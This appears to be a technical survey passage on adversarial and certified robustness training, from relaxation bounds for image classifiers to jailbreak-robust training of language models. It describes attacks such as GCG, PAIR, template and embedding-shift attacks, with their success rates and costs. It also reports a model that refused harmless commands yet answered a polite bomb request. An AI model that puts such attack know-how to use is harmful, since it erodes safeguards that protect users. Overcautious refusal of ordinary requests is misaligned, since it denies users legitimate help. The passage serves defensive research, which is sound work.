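| LocalAlign | The user's instruction and the original data | Injected commands with answers close to the correct one | One generated command and its answer per example | Optimised injections and false facts |
| Worst insertion | The refusal and the harmful text | 32 positions in the refusal | 160 scored passages per example | Other harmful text and untried positions |
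| AdvGame | The original requests and the judge | Readable rewordings of each request | Up to 768 GPU-hours, including the defender's training | Gibberish and strategies the attacker has abandoned |

None of them uses the margin τ, but LocalAlign comes closest to training on a frozen $Y_\tau(x)$. Its warmed-up model acts as a reference model that supplies the wrong answers, which stay fixed while θ changes. Adding a margin would only require scoring each wrong answer and the correct one under the warmed-up model, with the command in the data, and dropping pairs whose log-odds is below τ. The remaining wrong answers would be confirmed members of the set, because membership requires only one input at which the log-odds reaches τ (a witness input). The generated input still might not be the witness input.

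Searches that miss different strings can also be combined. For the same model and the same log-odds, the highest of their lower bounds is also a lower bound, and at least as tight as any of the others. A defender could use a learned attacker for most of the training and run GCG on a small sample of requests to find strings that the attacker misses. But however many searches fail, they may all have missed a worse output, and ruling that out requires an upper bound.

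## Enlarging the set until it can be solved

Replacing a hard set with a larger one that is easier to maximise over is called a relaxation. The exact maximum over the larger set is an upper bound on the original maximum, because adding candidates cannot lower a maximum. Like the convex hull, the larger set can contain outputs that no input reaches, so training on the upper bound is safe but may be too strict. If the worst log-odds an attacker can reach is −1 but the upper bound is 2, training keeps changing the model to stop an attack that no input can produce.

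For a classifier, we could bound the objective for $Y_\tau(x)$ this way. Let $\bar\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ and $\bar\ell_\theta(y)$ be upper bounds, over all of A(x), on the two models' log-odds of class y over the safe answer s. A class with $\bar\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) < \tau$ cannot belong to the set, so

$$\max_{y \in Y_\tau(x)} \ell_\theta(y, x'_y) \;\le\; \max_{y \neq s,\; \bar\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) \ge \tau} \bar\ell_\theta(y).$$

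With ten classes, this takes nine bounds per model. A loose bound on the reference model can admit too many classes but never too few, whereas a weak search for witness inputs admits too few. The published methods bound the trained model's log-odds for every wrong class, without using the margin.

### Triangles in place of ReLUs

Wong and Kolter's method enlarges the reachable set one neuron at a time. A ReLU is linear if its input has the same sign for every image in A(x), so the difficulty comes from unstable neurons, whose input can have either sign.

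Suppose an unstable neuron has input v between a < 0 and b > 0, and output h = max(0, v). Wong and Kolter replace this equation with three inequalities:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge v, \qquad h \le \frac{b\,(v-a)}{b-a}.$$

With the range [−1, 2], the last inequality is h ≤ 2(v + 1)/3. On a graph of h against v, the inequalities allow a triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). At v = 1 the real neuron returns 1, but the triangle allows anything from 1 to 1.33. An interval bound is cruder because it uses only the range of h, from 0 to 2, ignoring how h depends on v. It allows a rectangle of area 6, compared with 1 for the triangle.

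The effect on an attack appears when neurons interact. Let a second neuron compute g = max(0, v − 1), and let the network's output be h − 2g. The true output rises to 1 at v = 1 and falls back to 0 at v = 2.

| Method | Worst case it allows | Largest output |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | v = 1, h = 1, g = 0 | 1 |
| Triangles | v = 1, h = 1.33, g = 0 | 1.33 |
| Intervals | h = 2 and g = 0 together | 2 |

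If the attacker needs an output above 1.5, the triangles prove that no attack exists, but the intervals do not. If the attacker needs 1.2, neither method gives a proof, although the network is safe.

### The dual and the training loss

With a triangle for every unstable neuron, finding the worst case becomes a linear program. Solving one for each image and each wrong class would still be far too slow for training. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ni and colleagues, 2020) cites measurements in which solving these programs took 34 to 1,523 times as long as computing a simpler bound.

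Wong and Kolter avoid solving the program by using its dual, a second linear program. Any allowed solution of the dual, even a poor one, gives a valid bound on the first program. They pick a solution that amounts to replacing the two lower edges of each triangle with a single line through the origin, parallel to the top edge. In the example, h is then at most 2(v + 1)/3 and g is at least (v − 1)/3, so

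$$h - 2g \;\le\; \tfrac23 (v+1) - \tfrac23 (v-1) \;=\; \tfrac43.$$

The input v cancels, which gives the bound of 1.33 without any search. Here the parallel lines give as tight a bound as the triangles, though in general they are looser. For a whole network, the calculation takes one backward pass, much like the one that computes gradients. In this pass, each unstable neuron multiplies the signal by b/(b − a), which is 2/3 in this example.

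The method also needs the limits a and b for every neuron. For the first layer, they follow directly from the radius ε. For each later layer, Wong and Kolter compute them by applying the same bound to the layers before it. Loose limits in early layers make the triangles in later layers larger.

Let $m_i$ be the resulting upper bound on the log-odds of wrong class i over the correct class. The training loss is cross-entropy with these bounds in place of the true log-odds:

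$$\bar L = \log\Big( 1 + \sum_i e^{m_i} \Big).$$

With two wrong classes and bounds of −3 and −1, the loss is 0.35. This loss can exceed the true robust loss even if every $m_i$ is exact, because different classes may have different worst images.

In 2018, Wong and Kolter used this approach to prove that no attack within a radius of 0.1 could raise a small network's test error on MNIST above 5.82%. Projected gradient ascent raised it to 4.11%, so the true worst-case error lies between the two. The same attack raised the error of an ordinarily trained network to 81.68%. Robust training increased the error on unaltered images from 1.07% to 1.80% and took 100 to 1,000 times as long as usual.

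### Why a looser bound can train better

Interval bound propagation (IBP) applies the rectangle to every neuron. To find the largest value of a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the top of its input's range and each negative weight by the bottom, then adds the results. It swaps top and bottom to find the smallest value. It then applies the ReLU to both values and moves to the next layer. This takes little more computation than running the network.

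Training with the looser interval bound usually produces a better network than training with the tighter bound. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the interval bound being relatively smooth and therefore easier to minimise. Training also adjusts the weights to suit the bound, so a bound that is very loose for an ordinary network can become fairly tight.

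*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues, 2023) reports exceptions to the rule. Wong and Kolter's tighter bound did better than intervals on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, and also when changes to an image were measured by their Euclidean length.

### The cost in robust accuracy

Training on an upper bound, known as certified training, can produce networks that are easier to attack than those from ordinary adversarial training. De Bartolomeis and colleagues compared the two using AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the best certified network's error rate under attack was up to 15 percentage points higher, and on TinyImageNet, a set of small photos in 200 classes, it was up to 20 points higher. Loose proofs cannot explain these gaps, because the errors came from real attacks. The gaps on unaltered images were larger, at up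 to 25 and 35 points. The exception was MNIST with a limit on how much each pixel could change, where the best certified network made fewer errors under attack.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues suggest that unstable neurons are responsible, because the relaxation is loose for those neurons. They tested the idea on artificial data, where a network has to tell which of two nested spheres a point lies on. Moving the spheres closer together widened the gap in robust error to as much as 35 points. Using a larger radius or letting the attacker move in more directions also widened it. When the classes are close together, the relaxed set can easily cross into the wrong class even if the true set does not.

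### Mixing an attack with a bound

An attack gives too low a value for the robust loss and a relaxation gives too high a value, so it is natural to try something in between. De Palma and colleagues call a loss expressive if one parameter α moves it continuously upwards from the attack's loss at α = 0 to the relaxation's loss at α = 1. Their simplest example, MTL-IBP, is a weighted average:

$$L_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\, L_{\mathrm{attack}} + \alpha\, L_{\mathrm{IBP}}.$$

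If the attack finds a loss of 0.5 and the interval bound is 8, their weighted average is 0.575 at α = 0.01 and 4.25 at α = 0.5. Another version, Exp-IBP, averages the logarithms of the two losses with the same weights and exponentiates the result, which gives 0.51 at α = 0.01 and 2 at α = 0.5.

A mixed loss is no longer an upper bound, so a low value proves nothing. After training, a verifier has to supply the proof by splitting the problem into cases. In the two-neuron example, it could split on the sign of v. If v ≤ 0, the output is 0. If v ≥ 0, h equals v, and the triangle for g limits the output to 1. A single split therefore recovers the exact maximum. With k unstable neurons there may be $2^k$ cases, so verifiers have a time limit, and an image counts as certified only if the proof is complete by then.

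The best mixture depends on the radius. On CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues got the best balance between accuracy and provable robustness with α between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP at a radius of 2/255, and with α around 0.5 at 8/255. The best networks did not come from the losses closest to the true worst case, which they estimated by running a verifier for 15 seconds on each pair of classes. The best training loss was above this estimate at 2/255 and below it at 8/255. Training on an accurate inner maximum is therefore not always best, at least when the network should be both accurate and easy to verify.

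### Certified training in 2026

Recent methods add a reference model. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, first train a network against attacks, then freeze it as a teacher. Their method, AD-CERT, minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{KL}\big( p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x') \big) + \alpha\, L_{\mathrm{IBP}},$$

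where x' is the image that an attack on the new network finds. The first term asks the new network to give the attacked image the class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. This also sets a finite target. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, the term stops pushing once the log-odds of cat over dog reaches 2.2, whereas cross-entropy with the label "cat" would keep pushing forever.

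The table compares each teacher with the network it helped to train. The teachers' certified accuracy is close to zero because the verifier could not finish any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

| Images and radius | Network | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
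| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | About 0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

At 8/255, AD-CERT's accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy differ by less than one percentage point, so its true robust accuracy is known to within a point. But its teacher, for which no proof exists, is still about 5 points more accurate under AutoAttack and nearly 20 points more accurate on unaltered images. The disadvantage that De Bartolomeis and colleagues described is now smaller under attack, but it remains. MNIST is again an exception, since AD-CERT did slightly better than its teacher under attack at a radius of 0.3. At the radius of 0.1 that Wong and Kolter used, its certified error is now 1.47%.

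Progress at the larger radius, 8/255, is slow. Well-tuned plain interval training, a method from 2018, certifies 35.28% of CIFAR-10 images, only about half a point less than AD-CERT. SortNet, an architecture without ReLUs, certifies 40.39%. Differences between methods also depend heavily on tuning. CC-Dist, De Palma's distillation method that copies the teacher's internal features, certified 64.60% at 2/255 in the original paper but only 59.80% when Melis and colleagues ran it with settings chosen for AD-CERT.

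*CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for certified training, had already raised this problem. It reports that the advantage of newer methods shrinks significantly once the older ones get the same training schedule and careful tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) ran 300 tuning trials per method and benchmark, looking for the best accuracy on unaltered images at each level of certified accuracy. At a radius of 8/255, each of the four methods, old and new, was best at some level of certified accuracy. At smaller radii, the newer methods were clearly ahead. They also found that researchers commonly tune on the test images. When they tuned on separate images instead, the results were worse in every case, so many published figures are probably too high.

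Verification time has also become an obstacle. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours checking the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 with a time limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut the total to 208 hours and did not change which settings came out best. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes 60 test problems from networks trained with MTL-IBP, and describes complete verification as "a major computational bottleneck" for further progress.

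All of these networks are small. On ImageNet photos reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the best of De Palma and colleagues' losses produced a network with certified robustness on 13.30% of images at a radius of 1/255. For full-size ImageNet photos, they cite a network that resisted attacks on 57.70% of images at 4/255, but without a proof that no other attack would succeed.

### Moving the embeddings of a prompt

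These guarantees do not carry over to jailbreaks, since the set of prompts an attacker may write has no radius to start from. Researchers can still borrow the idea of replacing a hard set with a smoother one. The first layer of a language model turns each token v into an embedding E(v). Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, let the attacker shift the embeddings instead of changing the text:

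$$A_{\mathrm{emb}}(x) = \big\{ \big(E(x_1)+\delta_1, \dots, E(x_n)+\delta_n\big) : \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon \big\}.$$

The shifts can point in any direction, so the search can use projected gradient ascent, as it does for images. Most of the points in this set don't correspond to any text.

The set leaves out most token attacks, so it is not a relaxation of the token problem. An attack that adds a string of gibberish makes the prompt longer, but $A_{\mathrm{emb}}(x)$ keeps the prompt's length fixed. The shifts are also small. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding length, whereas two embeddings of average length at right angles to each other are about 141% of that length apart.

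The value the search finds is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the token problem's maximum. If the highest log-odds any adversarial prompt can reach is 2, the maximum over the shifted embeddings could be 1 or 5, and gradient ascent may stop below it. Raising ε and adding spare positions would bring more prompts into the set, but an inexact search over a larger set still gives no upper bound.

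Xhonneux and colleagues use this attack in two training methods. For each harmful request, CAT takes ten gradient steps to make a fixed harmful response more likely. It then trains the model to make that response less likely and the refusal "Sorry, I can't do that" more likely at the shifted embeddings. It also trains on ordinary conversations so that the model stays useful. CAPO uses the squared IPO loss instead, with a frozen copy of the original model as the reference:

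$$\left( \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s \mid x+\delta)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta} \right)^2.$$

Here x + δ stands for the prompt with shifted embeddings, s for the refusal and y for the harmful response. With β = 0.25, the trained model's log-odds of refusing under attack should exceed the reference model's log-odds without an attack by exactly 2. The loss penalises overshooting this target, so CAPO doesn't need to train on ordinary conversations to keep the model from refusing everything. The reference model receives the clean prompt because giving it the attacked one made training unstable in early tests with DPO.

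### What the shortcut saves

R2D2, an earlier method, runs the token search GCG during training. Each attack takes 2,570 passes through the model, counting both forward and backward, compared with 20 for CAT or CAPO. Xhonneux and colleagues report a 299-fold reduction in passes over a whole training run. That matches their total for CAPO, while their total for CAT implies a reduction of about 700-fold. On a single GPU, one update took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with the new methods. At those rates, R2D2's 2,000 updates would take about 36 days and CAPO's 360 would take about 19 minutes.

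Despite the gap between the two sets, robustness to shifted embeddings carried over to real prompts. PAIR, which uses a language model to rewrite readable prompts, succeeded 40% of the time against a Zephyr-7B model trained with R2D2 and 10% of the time against one trained with CAT. The GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN attacks never succeeded against Phi-3-Mini trained with CAPO. However, each test used only 40 harmful requests, and no successes in 40 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. PAIR also remained effective against Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B after CAT.

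The gain in robustness seems to come from the attack itself. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO but did not perturb the embeddings, it became no more robust. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that this correlation is based on only four models, all versions of Gemma, so it is weak support for using one attack as a substitute for the other.

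They also found a flaw in earlier tests of usefulness. Many benchmarks leave out the formatting that marks a user's turn in a chat, while safety tests include it, so the R2D2 model could look helpful in one test and safe in the other. With the chat formatting on, it refused "Tell me a story" but answered a polite request for bomb-making instructions, because it had learned to refuse sentences phrased as commands. Models trained with the new methods refused far fewer harmless commands.

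Later work has widened the search beyond a single wording of the prompt. For each harmful response, DAT perturbs many generated prompts that would fall outside a small ball around one prompt. ASD trains on attacks written as real text.

### A paraphrase without words

The same kind of attack can substitute for harmless rewording. A user may ask one question in many ways, and some wordings get much worse answers. *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) compared the activations halfway through Llama-2-13B for 100 requests with ten paraphrases each. The paraphrase with the worst answer tended to be further from the original request than paraphrases usually are from one another. The correlation between this distance and the drop in quality was modest, at 0.36.

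Their method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing (LAP), therefore looks for the largest shift δ in a hidden layer that hardly changes the loss:

$$\max_\delta \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |J_\delta - J_0| \le c,$$

where $J_0$ is the model's loss on a good answer and $J_\delta$ is its loss after the shift. The limit c takes the place of a radius. It is meant to preserve the meaning of the request, on the theory that a true paraphrase should not make a good answer much less likely. Projection cannot enforce such a limit, so Fu and Barez turn it into a penalty with a Lagrange multiplier λ and minimise

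$$-\|\delta\| + \lambda\big( |J_\delta - J_0| - c \big)$$

over δ. After each step on δ they adjust λ, raising it if the loss has increased by more than c and lowering it otherwise. Once this inner loop ends, they hold δ fixed and train the model to lower $J_\delta$.

The limit c had very little effect on the size of the shift δ. With c at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, the norm of δ grew steadily throughout the inner loop, along almost the same path. Only λ differed, rising under the tightest limit and falling under the loosest. Since the norm was still growing when the search stopped, the number of steps probably affected the size of the shift more than c did. If so, c does not define the set of paraphrases in the way that ε defines a set of images.

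The inner problem also differs from those above in what it maximises. A shift within the limit changes the loss by at most c, so LAP avoids high-loss inputs by design. Any benefit must come from how the shift changes the gradient.

The table shows how often a judge model preferred each model's answer to GPT-4's, for the worst wording of each request and on average over wordings. Consistency training trains a model to give the same answer to two paraphrases. Latent adversarial training shifts the hidden layer without LAP's limit on the loss.

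| Training | Llama-3-8B, worst | Llama-3-8B, average | Mistral-7B, worst | Mistral-7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.44% | 15.39% | 0.01% | 12.62% |
| Added paraphrases | 1.77% | 13.75% | 1.64% | 12.38% |
| Consistency training | 3.09% | 11.64% | 1.00% | 10.50% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.04% | 14.98% | 1.38% | 12.06% |
| LAP | 1.99% | 15.48% | 1.59% | 14.05% |

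LAP had the best average on both models, but it was designed to improve results on the worst wording, and there at least one simpler method beat it on each model. Removing the penalty altogether lowered the worst-case score on Llama-3-8B from 4.98% to 1.56%, so having some limit may help even if its size hardly matters. But it is unclear why LAP scored 4.98% here when the table gives 1.99% for the same method, model and benchmark. This three-point difference between two runs of LAP is larger than most of the differences between methods.

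## What a low training loss does and does not show

Suppose training has finished, and on every training prompt the worst log-odds over the reference model's set is −5. At the stored inputs, the safe answer is then at least 148 times as likely as any harmful answer in the set. It is tempting to conclude that the model is robust, but that takes four premises:

1. Coverage: the set contains every unwanted output that an attacker can get from the trained model, and no other input is much worse for the trained model than the witness input.
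2. Exactness: the search found the highest loss, and the training steps lowered it.
3. Objective: the input with the highest loss is one on which the model makes an error, if such an input exists.
4. Generalisation: what is true of the training prompts is also true of new ones.

### Failures outside the set

Safety training can make a model more vulnerable to some attacks than the reference model was. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, attacked Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning for safety, using 200 harmful requests. After training, the success rate of ten steps of GCG, the token search, rose from 36% to 67%, while that of PAIR, which rewrites readable prompts, fell from 98% to 75%. They attribute the difference to the training data, which contained natural-language attacks but nothing like GCG's strings. Ten steps is a very short search, though,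 so some of the GCG failures may have existed before training and become easier to find.

A set built from the original model would probably have contained the right outputs here, since PAIR broke that model on nearly every request. But it would have lacked the right inputs, because a search with PAIR stores readable prompts as witness inputs and the new weakness was to gibberish.

Pushing the log-odds at the witness input even lower would not have helped. Suppose training never raises the log-odds of an unwanted output by more than Δ, whatever the input. Then for every adversarial input x',

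$$\ell_\theta(y, x') \;\le\; \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y, x') + \Delta \;\le\; \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y, x'_y) + \Delta.$$

This bound does not depend on the trained model's log-odds at the witness input. If the reference model's log-odds at that input is 2 and Δ is 1, the trained model's log-odds could be as high as 3 at some other input, whether training has lowered its log-odds at the witness input to −1 or to −20.

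The same inequality is more reassuring about outputs outside the set. Under every input, their log-odds are below τ in the reference model and therefore below τ + Δ in the trained model. With τ = −5 and Δ = 3, the trained model still prefers the safe answer to each of these outputs by at least 2 in log-odds. A margin of 0.5 gives no such protection, which is how output b in the worked example could escape. A low margin can therefore compensate for moderate changes during training, but replacing an outdated witness input requires a new search.

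### What Danskin's theorem requires

Each training step treats the worst input as fixed, although the worst input depends on θ. Danskin's theorem says when this is legitimate. In the form that Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, gives, it assumes that A(x) is closed and bounded, that the loss is continuous, and that the gradient with respect to θ exists and is continuous in both θ and the input. Write φ(θ) for the robust loss at x and A*(θ) for the set of inputs that attain it. The slope of φ in a direction d is then

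$$D_d\,\varphi(\theta) = \max_{x^* \in A^*(\theta)} \big\langle d, \, \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x^*), y) \big\rangle.$$

If a single input attains the maximum, the gradient of the robust loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at that input, and a small step against it lowers the robust loss unless the gradient is zero. If several inputs tie for the maximum, a step has to lower the loss at all of them to lower the robust loss.

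Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary, without the condition about ties, that the gradient at any one maximiser gives a direction of descent. Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, disproved this with a counterexample and showed that a step in that direction can raise the robust loss at any learning rate.

A model with two parameters is enough to see why. Suppose two jailbreaks, A and B, have the losses

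$$L_A = 1 + \theta_1, \qquad L_B = 1 - 2\theta_1 + \theta_2.$$

At θ = (0, 0) both losses are 1. The gradient for A is (1, 0), so a step of size 0.1 against it moves θ to (−0.1, 0). The loss for A falls to 0.9, but the loss for B rises to 1.2, and the robust loss rises with it. Moving to (−0.1, −0.3) instead lowers both losses to 0.9.

Latorre and colleagues' method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), looks for steps of the second kind. It collects several adversarial examples for the same input and combines their gradients, weighting them to approximate the steepest descent direction (*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, 2024). In the example, weights of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B give the combined gradient (0.1, 0.3), and subtracting it leads to (−0.1, −0.3).

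Exact ties may be rare, but a near tie can cause the same trouble because training steps have finite size. If the loss for B had started at 0.95, the step against A's gradient would still have raised it to 1.15. Near ties seem to be common for images. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* compares perturbations of the same image found from different starting points. These perturbations stay well apart but have similar losses.

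The counterexample removes a guarantee but gives little reason to change how people train networks. On CIFAR-10, DDi made networks robust faster early in training, but only if they had smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations across a batch of examples. With ReLUs and batch normalisation, ordinary adversarial training still did better, and Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain this. Cevher also tells students that the lack of descent "does not seem to matter" in practice.

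An inexact search is a more ordinary problem. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) bounds the error that it causes in the gradient by

$$L_{\theta x} \sqrt{\delta / \mu},$$

where δ measures how far the search is from convergence, $L_{\theta x}$ limits how fast the gradient changes as the input moves, and μ is the least downward curvature of the loss around its maximum. Making δ a hundred times smaller makes the bound ten times smaller. But the assumption about curvature implies a single peak, so the bound does not cover a search that has stopped in the wrong place.

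*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of this. The loss is $\max(0, \theta x')^2$, and the attacker chooses x' between −1 and 1. At θ = 1, the worst input is x' = 1, with a loss of 1. The loss is flat at x' = 0, so a search that starts there stays there and returns a loss of 0. The gradient with respect to θ is also 0 there, so training stops with a recorded loss of 0, although the true robust loss is 1.

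Real searches also often stop too soon. Liang and colleagues ran two of AutoAttack's components for more steps than usual on 88 CIFAR-10 and 85 ImageNet images, and found that the default step limit often ended the search before it reached its best value.

Mądry and colleagues offer a weaker argument that still holds. If the search finds an input that actually fools the model, a step against the gradient there lowers the loss on that input, even if worse inputs exist. Training therefore makes progress, but only on one input at a time.

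### When the highest loss is not an error

Suppose the search does find the exact maximum. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, point out that the result may still not be an attack, because cross-entropy and classification error are different things. Take a photo of a cat and two altered versions of it:

| Altered image | Cat | Dog | Fox | Cross-entropy | Best wrong class's log-odds over cat |
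|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.08 | −0.03 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.06 |

The classifier labels A correctly but labels B "dog". Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct label, "cat", which is lower for A. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore picks A and misses the error on B, and training on A may not fix that error.

Robey and colleagues give the two sides different objectives:

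$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[ L(f_\theta(x^*), y) \big] \quad \text{where} \quad x^* \in \arg\max_{x' \in A(x)} \; \max_{j \neq y} \; \big( z_j(x') - z_y(x') \big).$$

The attacker maximises a quantity that is positive exactly when some wrong class scores higher than the correct one. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, which is smooth and, when suitably scaled, never smaller than the classification error. The attacker is therefore not maximising the defender's loss, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

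They also write that the usual formulation "voids all guarantees" of robustness, which seems too strong to me. A classifier can make an error only if it gives the correct class a probability of ½ or less, and the cross-entropy is then at least log 2, or about 0.69. So if the exact maximum of the cross-entropy is below 0.69, no attack exists. In the example the maximum is 1.08, which doesn't show whether an attack exists. The problem arises only at losses above 0.69, but that is where training relies most on the search.

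BETA (best targeted attack) runs gradient ascent on $z_j - z_y$ separately for each wrong class j and keeps the best result, which takes nine searches per image on CIFAR-10. Against nine leading CIFAR-10 networks, 30 steps of BETA gave accuracies within 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's, although AutoAttack combines four attacks with 100 steps and five restarts. An existing targeted attack with the same number of steps as BETA did as well or very slightly better, so the new formulation explains why such attacks work more than it improves on them.

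Training against BETA mainly helped with robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on test images peaks and then declines as training goes on. With ordinary ten-step adversarial training, a ResNet-18's accuracy under a ten-step attack was 46.7% at its best point and 39.9% at the end. With BETA the figures were 45.7% and 45.4%, so stopping training at the right moment mattered less. But BETA did not make the best network more robust. Under a stronger attack, the best versions of the two networks scored 44.4% and 44.3%.

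For a classifier, the objective for $Y_\tau(x)$ maximises the log-odds of one wrong class at a time, so it avoids the problem in the table. For a language model, maximising this objective can still select a harmless case. Suppose that under some prompt a stored harmful answer has probability 0.001, the stored refusal has 0.0001, and other refusals share 0.99. The model almost always refuses, even though the log-odds of 2.3 suggests a serious failure. A judge model could assess sampled responses correctly, but its yes-or-no verdict would have no gradient for the search to follow.

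### Prompts that training never saw

In adversarial training, a model can keep improving on its training examples while it gets worse on new ones, which is called robust overfitting. The gap between training examples and new ones is wider for language models, because a few hundred harmful requests are a tiny sample of what people can write. A model that resists an optimised string may comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or in another language.

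Hu and colleagues trace this to an imbalance in the search. The goal of training is a low average robust loss over all the prompts and responses that occur in natural language, but training measures the average over a fixed dataset. Most methods search hard for the worst point close to each training prompt but do little about the small number of prompts.

Their method, DAT, adds the prompts that a diffusion language model writes for each harmful response. It minimises

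$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim D,\; x \sim p_{\mathrm{diff}}(\cdot \mid y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta} \; \ell_\theta(y, x + \delta) \Big] + \lambda \, L_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where D is the collection of harmful responses, $p_{\mathrm{diff}}$ is the diffusion model, δ shifts the prompt's embeddings, and $L_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL penalty on ordinary prompts. The shifts have no radius, so only the number of gradient steps limits them.

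Hu and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful requests. In the table, Best-of-N tries many random alterations of a request, and inpainting uses a diffusion model to write prompts. CAT shifts embeddings without the extra prompts, and MixAT combines embedding shifts with token attacks. In the last column, a request counts as broken if any of five attacks succeeded.

| Training | GCG | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
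|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts, no shifts | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

CAT and the diffusion prompts fail against different attacks. With either one alone, attacks still succeed on 88% of requests, compared with 36% when the two are combined. On Qwen2.5-14B, attacks succeeded on 18% of requests with DAT and 75% with MixAT.

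However, the gain depends heavily on the inpainting column, and Hu and colleagues also used inpainting to write the training prompts. The test requests came from a different benchmark, so DAT carries over to new requests. It is less clear whether it carries over to new kinds of attack. In Akhondzadeh and colleagues' comparison, DAT models did worse, failing on nearly half of the requests. DAT also made Qwen more reluctant to answer safe prompts that look suspicious. It answered 46.4% of them, compared with 74.8% before training and 54.4% with CAT.

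The best evidence for the diagnosis comes from varying the prompts. As the number of generated prompts per harmful behaviour rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of inpainting attacks fell from 54% to 22%. When the 16 prompts were the least effective of 1,000 instead of the most effective, the rate was 61%, higher than with one good prompt.

Hu and colleagues also prove that the average robust loss over generated prompts differs from the average over real ones by at most 2Mη. M bounds the size of the robust loss, and η is the average total variation distance between real and generated prompts, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. With M = 10 and η = 0.05, the two averages differ by at most 1. But no such M exists for the loss that DAT uses, because a log-odds has no upper or lower limit. Keeping only the most effective prompts also changes the distribution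 that the theorem describes. For these reasons, the experiments support DAT better than the theorem does.

### Attacking the finished model

A defender who wants to know whether all this worked should attack the trained model with full knowledge of how it was trained. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work from 2025 by Nasr and colleagues, whose adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against 12 defences that had originally reported failure rates near zero. (LocalAlign held up better than that, but it too failed more often against an attack that learned from its responses.)

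For a model trained on $Y_\tau(x)$, the natural adaptation is to look for failures that the reference model does not share:

$$\max_{x' \in A(x),\; y} \; \ell_\theta(y, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y, x') < \tau,$$

where y runs over unwanted outputs. This is as hard as any other attack, but it aims the search at the places where training is least likely to have looked.

Another test is to rebuild the set with the trained model as the new reference. Suppose the new search finds 50 harmful answers that the trained model prefers to refusing. If 35 of them were in the old set with different witness inputs, searching again for inputs would fix most of the problem. The other 15 would need a lower margin or a newer reference model. Running the same search on prompts held back from training tests generalisation. If the search finds nothing, running it on the original model,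 where it should find harmful answers, checks that the search works.

A success rate also doesn't show how much compute an attack used. Ehghaghi and colleagues estimate the arithmetic operations in each attack, at roughly two per parameter for every token the model processes, and calculate the average compute at which an attack has succeeded on half of the requests. The table gives this figure in teraFLOPs, or trillions of operations. The template attack wraps a request in ready-made tricks such as role-play or an encoding. Every attack gets at most ten attempts.

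| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Never reached half | 31.3 | 21.2 |
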